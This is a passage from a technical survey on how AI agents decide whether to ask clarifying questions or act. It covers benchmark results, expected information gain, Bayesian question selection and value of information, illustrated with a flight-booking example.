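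In the last pair, the group returns to "best worst rank" but adds limits. With a rent of at most 10,000 and a commute of at most 18 minutes, only apartment 3 qualifies, so the model should choose it. If the rent limit is instead 7,000, no apartment qualifies, and the model should propose either raising the rent limit to 10,000 and taking apartment 3, or raising the commute limit to 52 minutes and taking apartment 4.

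The full comparison has 720 such groups of six, or 4,320 prompts. The tasks are choosing an apartment, scheduling meetings, allocating objects to people, and stable matching, which pairs members of two groups so that no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Software solved each task exactly to find the right decision.

| | Right decision | Both tasks in a pair right | All six right | Errors where the model should have acted |
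|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% | 65.0% | 303 of 321 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% | 60.7% | 244 of 367 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.2% | 76.4% | 44.4% | 468 of 551 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.5% | 70.4% | 35.1% | Not reported |

A model that always intervened could get half the decisions right without getting a single pair right, which is why the pair score is useful. Astra recognised every infeasible request and nearly every case that needed a question, but it intervened unnecessarily in about 14% of the tasks where it should have acted. (The GPT-OSS scores count 92 unfinished answers as wrong.)

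This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that research agents mostly guess. The different set-ups probably explain much of this. Wen and colleagues' agents had to notice for themselves that something was missing, whereas Li and colleagues' prompts state the gap and list asking as one of the possible decisions, so a model may treat missing information as information it needs.

Some of the errors may also come from miscalculation. A model has to solve the problem under every possible preference and compare the answers before it can know that it needn't ask. Gemini made the right decision in about 98% of the apartment and meeting tasks but only 81% of the stable-matching tasks, which take more work to solve.

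### How the required output changes the decision

Li and colleagues gave three of the models 2,160 of the same tasks but varied the instructions on how to answer. One version specified which fields to fill in and what each should contain. Another also asked for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. The figures are the share of pairs in which both decisions were right.

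| | Original prompt | Exact fields | Exact fields and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.7% | 89.2% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 91.6% | 94.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.1% | 81.7% | 88.7% |

The clearer instructions changed both the models' decisions and how the models reported them. The software could read all of Astra's original answers, so formatting errors don't explain why Astra improved.

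The effect was larger in a separate set of 540 pairs, where Li and colleagues matched the two tasks in each pair on features that might reveal the answer, such as the number of solutions under each possible rule. Specifying the fields raised Astra's score from 76.7% to 98.3% of all pairs, and from 43.9% to 97.8% of pairs with a missing preference. Results from only one prompt could therefore be badly misleading about how well a model separates gaps that matter from gaps that don't.

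The results for complete answers depend even more on the prompt. A complete answer includes a suitable action, question or proposed change as well as the right decision. With the original prompt, 50.8% of Astra's answers passed the check for completeness, compared with 94.4% when the prompt specified the fields. Astra recognised all 720 infeasible requests in the main test, but none of those answers passed because the software checked for the resulting action in a field that the original prompt didn't consistently specify.

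The gain from asking for evidence is probably the most useful result for developers. An agent can list the best action for each plausible preference before it decides whether to ask a question, and the list will often show that the question is unnecessary. However, specifying the fields lowered Astra's accuracy on constraint tasks until Li and colleagues also asked for evidence. Once the fields were clear, reminding the models that they could intervene brought only small gains.

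The benchmark has one uncertain element at a time and a complete list of possibilities. A real traveller may have an unclear preference, an impossible budget and a reason for the trip that the agent hasn't thought of, all at once. Li and colleagues give no rule for which of several problems to address first.

### Stating two kinds of uncertainty

An agent that reports low confidence may have a difficult task, an unclear request or both. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent give a separate number for each. Action confidence, c, is how likely the agent thinks its next action is to help complete the task as it currently understands it. Request uncertainty, u, is how much the user has left unspecified. Both range from 0 to 1, and the prompt explains three points on the scale for u:

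- 0 means that the request specifies everything and has exactly one correct solution.
- 0.5 means that it leaves at least one choice open on which the user probably has a preference.
- 1 means that critical details are missing and many interpretations are equally valid.

At every step, the method works as follows:

1. The model reads the goal, the latest observation and the history, and reasons about the situation.
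2. It gives a value for u and explains it.
3. It proposes an action, gives a value for c and explains that too.
4. If u is at least θ, the agent asks for clarification instead of taking the action. (Here θ is a threshold, normally 0.5, and not the user's intent.)
5. The software adds the observation, the reasoning, both numbers, the explanations and the action to the history.

For the Berlin request, an agent might give c = 0.9 because it knows how to buy a ticket, and u = 0.5 because the user hasn't said what matters. It would then ask, since whether it asks depends only on u. If it couldn't load the booking page, c might fall to 0.3 while u stayed the same.

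Matsnev compared the method with two others that use a single confidence number. One discards the number after each step, and the other keeps it in the history. The tests used the existing benchmarks WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Matsnev removed details from half the tasks, leaving requests such as "put a mug somewhere". When the agent asked for clarification about one of these, it received the full request.

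The scores below are F1, which combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that were needed, with recall, the share of unclear requests on which it asked:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| | Shop, one number | Shop, one number kept | Shop, two numbers | Chores, one number | Chores, one number kept | Chores, two numbers |
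|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The method had the highest score in nine of the ten comparisons. On the chores, its average was 73% higher than the average for the method that discarded its one number. But an agent that asked about every request would have a precision of about 0.5 and a recall of 1, and so an F1 of about 0.67. The method's average was also about 0.67 on the chores, and it was well below that in the shop.

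The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using two numbers, either. All the agents could ask questions, and the prompts for the simpler methods suggested asking when a request was ambiguous. But Matsnev's prompt also instructed the model to be meticulous about anything left open, and required a question once u reached the threshold. These instructions might improve the score even if the agent gave only one number.

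In the shop, about three quarters of GPT-OSS's questions concerned requests that were already complete. Perhaps detailed requests were harder to fill, and the model asked for help when its search failed. If so, it was still treating a hard task as if it were an unclear request.

Results for individual models are probably noisy, because each comes from about 100 tasks run once. GLM-4.7 scored 0.58 in the shop with a threshold of 0.25 and 0.76 with a threshold of 0.5, although the two thresholds should give the same decisions if the model uses only the three marked points on the scale. On average, scores at these two thresholds differed little, while scores at 0.75 were clearly worse.

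Matsnev also reports what he calls capability dilution, in which the model spends so much of its reasoning on whether the request is clear that it neglects the task. Across five benchmarks, the average success rate fell from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with the two-number method. With about 2,500 runs per method, a difference this small could be due to chance. GPT-5.1's success rate fell much further on REAL, a set of simulated websites, from 32.1% to 19.2%. Its stated confidence also exceeded its actual success rate with every method on every benchmark.

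For the Berlin booking, the main weakness is that u describes the request but not its consequences. The agent may decide that u is 0.5 before it has searched for flights, and ask about price, timing and refunds without discovering that flight D satisfies all three. A developer could avoid this by letting the agent do harmless searches first and ask only if the preferences that are still unclear would lead to different bookings.

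### Preferences, common sense and safety

Whether an agent should ask also depends on where it can find the answer. *AmbiK*, the set of 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, divides ambiguous instructions into three types on this basis.

| | Share of pairs | Example | How much the robot should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 42% | Pouring coffee into a mug when there is a glass one and a ceramic one | Always |
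| Common sense | 42.5% | Choosing an appliance to toast bread | Rarely |
| Safety | 15.5% | Choosing a plate to heat chicken wings in a microwave | Sparingly, though obvious questions are more acceptable |

The reasoning comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that people in a conversation normally try to say as much as the listener needs. Someone who asks for a salad doesn't mention washing the vegetables, because any competent cook would do it. Someone who wants them unwashed has to say so. But the robot can't tell from general knowledge which mug a person likes, so it has to ask. The robot should usually know the answers to safety questions too, but a needless question about a plate is less harmful than a fire in the microwave.

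These rules are useful defaults, but "always ask" is too strong for preferences. Many people don't care which mug they get, and under the shared-action test the robot could choose one without asking. The dataset's scoring is also cruder than its explanation, because it counts a request for help as correct for preferences and incorrect for both other types. A cautious question about safety therefore scores no better than asking whether to wash the lettuce.

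The original experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, all now outdated. Most of the methods tested almost always or almost never asked for clarification, regardless of the type of ambiguity. These included KnowNo, whose prediction sets don't show why several actions remain.

### What one choice reveals

Suppose the agent shows the user all the flights and the user picks Flight A. The agent now knows what to book but not why the user wants it. Flight A has the lowest fare, and it also lands in the evening, which might suit someone who works during the day. If the cheapest flight on the next trip lands in the morning, the agent won't know whether the user would prefer it.

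Suppose that before the user chose, the agent assigned a probability of 0.6 to a low fare being the user's priority and 0.4 to an evening arrival. Either priority would have led the user to pick A, so the likelihoods in Bayes' rule are equal and the probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4. Watching the user make the same choice from the same list again wouldn't change them either.

The agent needs a question that the two kinds of user would answer differently, such as "Would you take a morning flight if it cost €40 less?" Suppose 90% of users who care about price would say yes, against 10% of those who want to arrive in the evening. After a yes, the probability that price is the reason becomes

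$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1} \approx 0.93$$

and after a no it falls to 0.14. "Are you happy with flight A?" would get a yes from both. The agent doesn't need to ask the better question before booking A, since the answer matters only for later trips.

An agent can get some of the same evidence from the user's wording, without asking a question. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* with a flight-booking game. One player received a hidden set of preferences over eight features, such as airline and price, and described the flight they wanted from a set of three. The other had to choose flights for them over six rounds and could ask for another description. If the first player says "the JetBlue flight" and that flight is also expensive, the choice alone suggests that they may like expensive flights, but the wording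 suggests that they chose it for the airline.

Lin and colleagues modelled how likely a person with preferences θ is to say u, which here stands for the words used:

$$P(u \mid \theta) = \alpha\,P_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

The first probability applies if the person is only trying to identify the best flight in the current list, and the second applies if they are describing what they like in general. The weight α was 0.5. Bayes' rule then turns this into a belief about the preferences.

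The researchers tested the inferred preferences on new sets of three flights, where random guessing would find the best one a third of the time. The model found it 52.8% of the time using only the flights that players had indicated, 57.8% using only their descriptions of what they liked, and 59.1% using both. The system used a small language model that is now outdated. The players were also trying to convey preferences that the researchers had given them, whereas a real customer who says "the cheap JetBlue one" may only be identifying a row on the screen.

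A change in someone's behaviour can also reveal a preference. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, used this to teach robots which objects in a scene matter to a person. In one example, someone guides a robot to a bin, going straight across a shirt on the floor but taking a detour around a drill. The instruction is the same both times and mentions neither object. Their method works in four steps:

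1. The software looks for two demonstrations that differ noticeably although the instruction gives no reason for it.
2. GPT-4 reads descriptions of both scenes, suggests preferences that could explain the difference and gives each a probability.
3. If the entropy of these probabilities is below a threshold, the robot adopts the most likely preference. Otherwise it asks the person.
4. GPT-4 uses the preference to select the objects that the robot should pay attention to, and the robot learns from the demonstrations with everything else removed.

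After seeing a person avoid a drill, a real robot also avoided a laptop, which it hadn't encountered in training. In simulation, the method without questions tended to do better than the alternatives, but the improvement was statistically significant for only four of nine preferences. Questions helped with personal preferences that GPT-4 couldn't guess, such as a favourite food. In a study with 12 people, robots that asked questions did better than those that guessed.

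The entropy in step 3 measures how ambiguous the user's preference is. "Avoid electronics" and "avoid sharp tools" both explain the detour around the drill, so the robot may ask which is right even though it would take the same path either way. The answer doesn't affect its path until it encounters something like a laptop, which is electronic but not sharp.

### Why aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty don't settle it

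Researchers sometimes use the aleatoric/epistemic distinction to decide whether an agent should ask a clarifying question, as Zhang and Choi did with Intent-Sim. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue that this distinction no longer holds once an agent can talk to the user.

Uncertainty is traditionally called epistemic if more information can reduce it and aleatoric if it can't. Uncertainty about why the user chose flight A seems aleatoric if the agent can use only the conversation so far, but epistemic if it can ask another question. The label changes although the user's preferences and the flights stay the same. Kirchhof and colleagues cite Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded that the labels mainly reflect which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce. An agent can't use such a label to decide whether to ask, because it has to make that decision before it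 can apply the label.

Researchers also define the terms in conflicting ways. Suppose an agent has narrowed the user's reason to price or evening arrival, and the two predict opposite choices on the next trip. The agent's epistemic uncertainty is very high under some definitions, because the remaining explanations disagree completely, and low under others, because only two explanations remain. The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to measure separately. Kirchhof and colleagues review one set of experiments, covering many estimation methods, in which the rank correlations between estimates of the two kinds were between 0.8 and 0.999.

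Kirchhof and colleagues still consider the terms useful for some purposes, such as choosing training examples. For conversations with users, they propose looking at what is underspecified and whether the user can supply it. Users can usually explain what they want, but they may not know a missing fact. The flight agent can ask the user whether the evening arrival mattered, but it has to get the fares from the airline.

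## Choosing which question to ask

Even when the user can settle the doubt, the agent has to choose which question to ask. For the Berlin booking it could ask about price, arrival time, refunds, luggage or seats, but few people will tolerate being asked all five. Most methods for choosing treat a question as an experiment and the user's answer as its result. Bayesian experimental design, which goes back to the 1950s, is a branch of statistics for choosing the experiment whose result should teach the experimenter the most.

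### Expected information gain

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. The agent proposes several candidate questions.
2. For each question, it predicts how a user with each possible intent would answer.
3. It uses Bayes' rule to work out the belief that each answer would leave.
4. It averages the entropy of those beliefs, weighting each by the chance of getting that answer, and subtracts the average from the current entropy.
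5. It asks the question with the largest difference, updates its belief on the real answer and starts again.

The difference in step 4 is the question's *expected information gain*:

$$EIG(q) = H[P(\theta)] - \sum_{a} P(a \mid q)\,H[P(\theta \mid q,a)]$$

The flight agent's starting belief (0.5 for price first, 0.3 for a noon deadline, 0.2 for a refundable ticket) has 1.49 bits of entropy. Suppose each user has only one priority and answers truthfully. If the agent asks "Is price what matters most?", a yes leaves no uncertainty. A no leaves probabilities of 0.6 for the noon deadline and 0.4 for the refundable ticket, which have 0.97 bits of entropy. Each answer is equally likely, so the average remaining entropy is 0.49 bits and the expected information gain is 1.00 bit.

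| Question | Chance of a yes | Bits left after a yes | Bits left after a no | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is price what matters most? | 0.5 | 0 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Must you arrive by noon? | 0.3 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Do you need a refundable ticket? | 0.2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

The agent should therefore ask about price. If it asks questions until it is certain, it will need 1.5 on average when it starts with price, 1.7 when it starts with the deadline and 1.8 when it starts with the refund. A yes/no question provides at most one bit of information, and it provides a full bit only when both answers are equally likely.

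The same quantity has another form, which is often easier to compute:

$$EIG(q) = H[P(a \mid q)] - \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\,H[P(a \mid q,\theta)]$$

The term before the minus sign measures how unpredictable the answer is now, and the term after it measures how unpredictable the answer would still be if the agent knew the intent. The second term is zero for the three questions in the table, but it can be large for a vague question. Take the earlier question about whether the arrival time matters, to which 90% of users with a noon deadline and 20% of the others would reply "the earlier the better". Suppose everyone else says it doesn't matter. The answer then has 0.98 bits of entropy, more than the answer to "Must you arrive by noon?", but 0.65 bits would remain even if the agent knew the intent. The agent therefore gains only 0.33 bits from the vague question, compared with 0.88 from the precise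 one.

### Where the possible intents come from

The calculation needs a list of intents, and the methods differ mainly in how they get one. This is easiest for a shop with a fixed stock. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) had GPT-4 find out which of ten similar products a customer wanted. GPT-4 proposed eight yes/no questions and, for every product, scored each answer 1 if it was consistent with the product's description and 0 if it wasn't. Ordinary software then used these scores as P(a | q, θ) in Bayes' rule and did the rest of the calculation.

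In 150 such tasks, with GPT-4 also playing the customer, the method found the right product more often after three questions than two baselines did after four. The baselines were GPT-4 with a plain prompt and ReAct, a prompting method that has the model reason before it acts. Three yes/no answers can separate only eight products, so no method could have been right every time after three questions. These results are now dated, as are the others below from GPT-4 and its contemporaries, but later methods still divide the work between the model and the software in the same way.

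A person's taste in news doesn't come as a list of ten items. In OPEN, a system from Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, the intent is a set of weights. GPT-4 names ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. A statistical model then searches the possible comparisons between two options with two features each (there are 990) for the one with the highest expected gain. GPT-4 words it as an ordinary question, with an invented example article beside each option. The chance that a user with weights θ picks option x over option y is

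$$P(x \text{ over } y \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot \phi(x) - \theta \cdot \phi(y))}}$$

where φ lists an option's features and the dot means adding up the weights of the features it has. A traveller with a weight of 2 for a low fare and 1 for an early arrival would pick a cheap late flight over an expensive early one 73% of the time. One surprising choice therefore shifts the weights without ruling anything out.

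Handa and colleagues recruited about 40 people for each version of the system, who answered questions for five minutes and then chose between real newspaper articles in 15 pairs. OPEN scored highest on a measure that rewards learning the person's tastes early. It beat GPT-4 working without the statistical model, whether GPT-4 asked for comparisons or asked open questions. Part of the advantage came from the statistical model, which predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from the same answers. GPT-4's wording of the questions also helped. People who saw bare lists of features instead of GPT-4's sentences gave much less useful answers, and one reported being "thoroughly confused". The weakness of the design is that the ten features stay fixed, so if GPT-4 leaves a feature off the list at the start, no later question can cover it.

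Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, instead have the model write several complete solutions and treat each as a possible intent. One of their examples is a request for a program that removes "all elements that occur more than once" from a list. Some programs would turn 4, 4, 3, 5, 5 into just 3, and others into 4, 3, 5. Each program gives exactly one result, so the expected gain of a question is the entropy of the shares:

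$$EIG(q) \approx -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the sampled programs that give answer k. Suppose 12 of 20 programs return 3 and the other eight all return 4, 3, 5. Asking what the program should return for that list gains 0.97 bits, while asking about a list without repeats gains nothing. Software can run the programs, so the predicted answers contain almost no errors.

The researchers tested this on 47 competition-level programming tasks from a benchmark called APPS. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, asked questions by proposing test cases for the user to mark true or false. About 36% of its programs were correct at first. After four questions, 62.9% were correct if it asked each question without comparing alternatives, and 75.3% if it chose the most informative of five candidates each time. On an easier benchmark, choosing made a difference of only two percentage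 points. A reference program answered in place of a user, so the answers were never vague or mistaken. Extra test cases can also help a model with a task that was clear from the start, and Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from this.

*CLAIM* (2026) chooses a question without listing intents. Several language models answer the request before and after a simulated user replies to each candidate question, and software groups the answers by meaning. The system picks the question that reduces the entropy of the groups the most. This method works for almost any request, but a reply could lead the models to agree on a wrong answer.

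### Allowing for uncertain answers

A method that assumes each intent leads to one definite answer will favour any question that splits the candidates evenly. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a game of guessing a famous person. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" divides the candidates almost in half, but only because nobody knows the answer for most of them. In the paper's illustrative figures, the answer has 0.89 bits of entropy, and 0.88 would remain even if the agent knew who the person was, so the question gains only 0.01 bits of information about the person's identity. For "Is this person European?" the figures are 0.97 and 0.17, a gain of 0.80 bits.

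BED-LLM, the method the paper introduces, computes both terms. At each turn, the model lists about 15 candidates that fit the conversation so far, and the software discards any that an earlier answer contradicts. The model also proposes 15 questions, and its token probabilities for the possible answers serve as P(a | q, θ). Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on Twenty Questions, in which the agent can ask 20 yes/no questions to identify a hidden target. The agent knows the target's category but has no list of possible targets. The table shows the percentage of the 100 targets in each category that GPT-4o identified.

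| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Prompt to reason first | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Most even split of the candidates | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| Highest entropy of the answer | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| Highest expected gain (BED-LLM) | 93 | 86 | 64 |
| The same, without discarding contradicted candidates | 25 | 52 | 19 |

The lead over the simpler entropy rule could be chance with animals, since each figure has a margin of error of a few points, but with celebrities it is too large for that. Subtracting the extra term takes no further model calls, because both terms use the same predicted answers, so there is little reason to leave it out. Judging by the last row, keeping the candidates consistent with the conversation seems to matter even more than the formula.

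The uncertainty of answers also matters when interpreting the user's reply. If a user says "the earlier the better", a method that only keeps or discards intents would rule out the price-first user, who still has a probability of 0.24 in the earlier calculation. *CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with DeepSeek-V3.2, in a version of Twenty Questions with a known list of 111 targets. Uncertainty of Thoughts, an older method that discards intents outright, found 60.4% of the targets. Its success rate rose to 90.1% when unexpected answers made a target less likely instead of eliminating it and the method could stop once it was 80% sure. This version needed an average of 12.8 questions instead of 7.2. When it had to be completely certain before stopping, it used nearly all 20, because answers that never eliminate a target can't make another one certain.

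### Yes/no, multiple choice, open questions and examples

The form of a question limits how much the answer can reveal and determines how much work it makes for the user.

| Form | Example | Expected gain | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Is price what matters most? | 1.00 bit | Say one word |
| Multiple choice | Which matters most: price, arriving by noon or a refund? | 1.49 bits | Read and compare the options |
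| Open | What matters most to you about this flight? | Up to 1.49 bits, and possibly an intent that the agent had not considered | Think of an answer and phrase it |
| Example to judge | Would you rather have flight A or flight B? | 0.77 to 1.00 bit | Look at two flights |

The range in the last row comes from the user who needs a refundable ticket. Flights A and B are worth 0.1 and 0.2 to that user, who has little reason to prefer either. The agent gains 1 bit from the comparison if that user always picks B, and 0.77 bits if the user picks at random. Concrete examples are easy to judge, but people can pick one for a reason the agent didn't intend to ask about.

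A question that splits the possible intents into n equal groups yields log₂ n bits, so more answer options can mean more information. Kobalczyk and colleagues point out that the most informative question would therefore list every possible solution and make the user examine each one. They recommend questions with a few answers that divide the possibilities evenly.

In their programming test, they also tried giving the user an input and asking what the program should return, which is closer to an open question than asking whether a test case is true or false. After four such questions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 75.1% without selection and 87.2% with it, both about 12 points higher than with true/false questions. The answers came from a reference program, which could produce an output as easily as a true/false answer, but a person would have to work out the output.

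Multiple-choice questions can shorten a conversation, but they may work poorly when the options overlap. When Arnould and colleagues let their system replace yes/no questions with multiple-choice ones, its success rate in Twenty Questions rose from 82.9% to 89.2%, and the average conversation shrank from 12.8 questions to 8.8. On 100 murder mysteries with five suspects each, its success rate fell from 46% to 38%, apparently because the model wrote overlapping options. A flight-booking agent would make the same mistake if it offered "price, convenience or early arrival", since someone with a noon deadline could reasonably choose either convenience or early arrival. The changes in success rate are small enough to be chance, but the drop of four questions per game in Twenty Questions is clear.

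Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM on learning users' taste in films. The agent asked each of 200 simulated users five multiple-choice questions, all with a "none of the above" option, and then recommended ten films, which the model playing the user rated from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those from a plain prompt or the simpler entropy rule. Its lead was clearest when different models played the agent and the user, which is encouraging because real users don't answer the way the agent's own model does.

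Open questions are the hardest to score in advance, because the software can't list every possible reply and has to estimate the average from a sample of replies. They may still be the best choice when the agent doesn't know what the possibilities are. In Handa and colleagues' study, open questions did far better than comparisons when GPT-4 made the predictions, and participants reported about the same mental effort for both. The open questions used the method that worked best for news articles in GATE, an earlier comparison of question types. Some participants complained that the chatbot repeated itself or had its own agenda.

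### Missing intents and unreliable probabilities

The software can only compare questions using the intents the model has listed, and language models tend to list the obvious ones. When Choudhury and colleagues sampled 200 candidates at the same point in a guessing game, most were the same few very famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh. Candidates can also contradict what the user has said. GPT-4o-mini once suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after being told that the person was male. BED-LLM reduces both problems by asking for a varied list in a single request and checking every name against the earlier answers.

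A biased list of possible answers can make a good question look worthless. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, trained a model to play Twenty Questions about animals with a list that contained only mammals. On that list, "Is it a mammal?" has an expected gain of about zero, although it is an excellent question when the target could be any animal. The trained model did worse than the untrained one on non-mammals, and it did worse on mammals than a model trained on a mixed list.

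The model's probabilities are another source of error. Kobalczyk and colleagues tried weighting each sampled animal by the probability the model gave it, which worked worse than treating all the samples as equally likely. With GPT-4o-mini, the weighted version scored 6.0 out of 10 for how highly it ranked the right animal after ten questions, compared with 6.8 for the unweighted version. Simply asking the model to choose the best of its own five questions scored 6.6, so the calculation added very little for that model.

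Kriz and colleagues found that BED-LLM brought only modest gains with a small Gemma 4 model, and on some categories did worse than the same model answering without a reasoning step. They suggest that the model may be too poor at predicting the possible targets and answers. Size alone can't explain the result, because in Choudhury and colleagues' tests BED-LLM raised the success rate of an older model with 8 billion parameters from 8% to 63% on animals. The newer model may already ask better questions without BED-LLM.

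A user's answer may also fit none of the listed intents. Suppose the flight agent asks "Is price what matters most?" and the user replies "I'm bringing my dog." If that reply has zero probability under all three intents, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and produces no belief. The agent has to notice this and write a new list. BED-LLM generates new candidates at every turn, which gives it a chance to recover, while Arnould and colleagues tested their method only with a fixed list. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has its agent imagine how a user would answer each candidate question, and includes "That is irrelevant" among the possible answers. Kobalczyk and colleagues leave "I don't know" out of their calculation and treat it as random noise. Leaving it out seems risky when the questions are about preferences, because users often haven't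 made up their minds.

### Looking more than one question ahead

Choosing the best next question doesn't always produce the best conversation. Suppose the user is going to a conference and the agent needs to know whether they have to arrive by noon. The agent may learn nothing about this from the answer to "Which conference?", so the question's immediate gain is zero. But once the agent has the name, it can look up the programme and ask whether the user needs to be at the opening session. An agent that scores one question at a time would never ask for the name.

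Arnould and colleagues' method, CA-BED, builds a tree of possible conversations. At each point, it considers three questions, predicts the answers, makes a soft update to the belief, and repeats this for the next turn. It scores each question by the best result the agent could reach after each answer, averaged over the answers. With yes/no answers, each turn multiplies the number of branches by six (three questions times two answers), so a tree covering two further turns has 36. Storing the predicted answers for reuse avoids many model calls.

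| | Twenty Questions | Murder mysteries |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 57.7% | 27.6% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 60.4% | 29.0% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts, softened | 90.1% | 33.0% |
| CA-BED | 82.9% | 46.0% |

These results don't show how much looking ahead helps, because Uncertainty of Thoughts looks equally far ahead and the researchers tested no version that considers only the next question. Most of the improvement in Twenty Questions seems to come from softer updates. For the murder mysteries, Arnould and colleagues also gave the finished conversations to a stronger reasoning model. It named the murderer in 94.9% of the conversations from plainly prompted agents but only 43.0% of those from agents using CA-BED. They suggest that plainly prompted agents often guess outright and get a confirmation, which makes the murderer easy to identify from the transcript. Even so, CA-BED's higher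 success rate on the mysteries is not good evidence that its questions drew out more information.

Kriz and colleagues isolated the effect of planning ahead by training some models to value the information from one question and others to value the information from several. In a diagnosis task adapted from Schütz and colleagues, a seemingly useless first question makes the useful ones possible, and the model trained to look two steps ahead did much better. The benefit was small in ordinary Twenty Questions. Planning ahead is probably worthwhile only when some questions depend on the answers to others.

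Calculating expected gain at every turn can take too long for a user who is waiting for a reply. On the 100 animals, BED-LLM took two and a half hours with a 72-billion-parameter model, while a plain prompt took 26 minutes. In Kriz and colleagues' tests, BED-LLM took about 40 minutes per game, 61 times as long as their own model, which was trained to ask informative questions with a reward based on expected gain. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) also moves the calculation into training, so the agent doesn't have to repeat it during a conversation.

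### Information that makes no difference

Suppose that half of all travellers like window seats and half like aisle seats, whatever else they care about. If the agent counts the seat as part of the intent, asking "Window or aisle?" gains exactly one bit, the same as asking about price. But if the user can change seats freely after booking, the answer doesn't help the agent choose a flight. If the probability of a price-first user were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the price question would gain only 0.97 bits, and an agent that chose the question with the most information gain would ask about the seat instead.

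Defining the intent more narrowly solves part of this problem. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of a film recommender that asks about ice cream. The answer is hard to predict, but it provides no information about θ if θ covers only taste in films. For programming, they suggest measuring uncertainty about a program's output rather than its text, because many different programs do the same thing. The flight agent could likewise define θ as the user's best flight, and the seat question would then score zero.

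Information gain doesn't measure how much an answer matters. An agent that can't decide between two flights €2 apart would gain one bit by asking, and so would an agent that doesn't know whether the user has to land before or after a wedding. The usual remedy, used in *Value of Information* (2026), is to score each question by its value of information, or how much its answer would improve the booking.

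## Deciding whether to ask or to act

A question takes up the user's time and attention, so it has to improve the booking enough to justify the interruption. The agent can estimate the improvement from the belief and the table of values it used to choose flight A. It also needs a penalty for asking, on the same scale as the flight values.

### The value of a question

Decision theorists have used the value of information since the early 1960s. For a question q, it is

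$$VOI(q) = \sum_{a} P(a \mid q)\,\max_{x} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid q,a)\,U(x,\theta) \;-\; \max_{x} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\,U(x,\theta)$$

The part after the minus sign is the value the agent expects if it acts now, which is 0.58 with flight A. The part before it is the value the agent expects if it hears the answer first and then chooses the best flight given its updated belief.

Suppose the agent asks "Is price what matters most?" Half of users say yes, and the agent books flight A, which is worth 1.0 to them. The other half say no, which leaves probabilities of 0.6 for the noon deadline and 0.4 for the refundable ticket. Flight B is then the best choice, with an expected value of 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, compared with 0.64 for flight C. The average over both answers is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.84, so the question is worth 0.84 − 0.58 = 0.26.

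The agent should ask only if this value exceeds the cost c of asking:

$$VOI(q) > c(q)$$

If several questions pass, the agent should ask the one with the largest difference. If the user would accept a flight worth 0.1 less to avoid the question, asking about price gives 0.84 − 0.1 = 0.74, which is more than the 0.58 from booking flight A without asking. If the user would accept a flight worth 0.3 less, asking gives 0.54, so the agent should book flight A without asking.

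| Question | Information gain (bits) | Expected value after the answer | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is price what matters most? | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| Must you arrive by noon? | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Do you need a refundable ticket? | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Does the arrival time matter? | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Price, arriving by noon or a refund? | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Window or aisle? | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0 |

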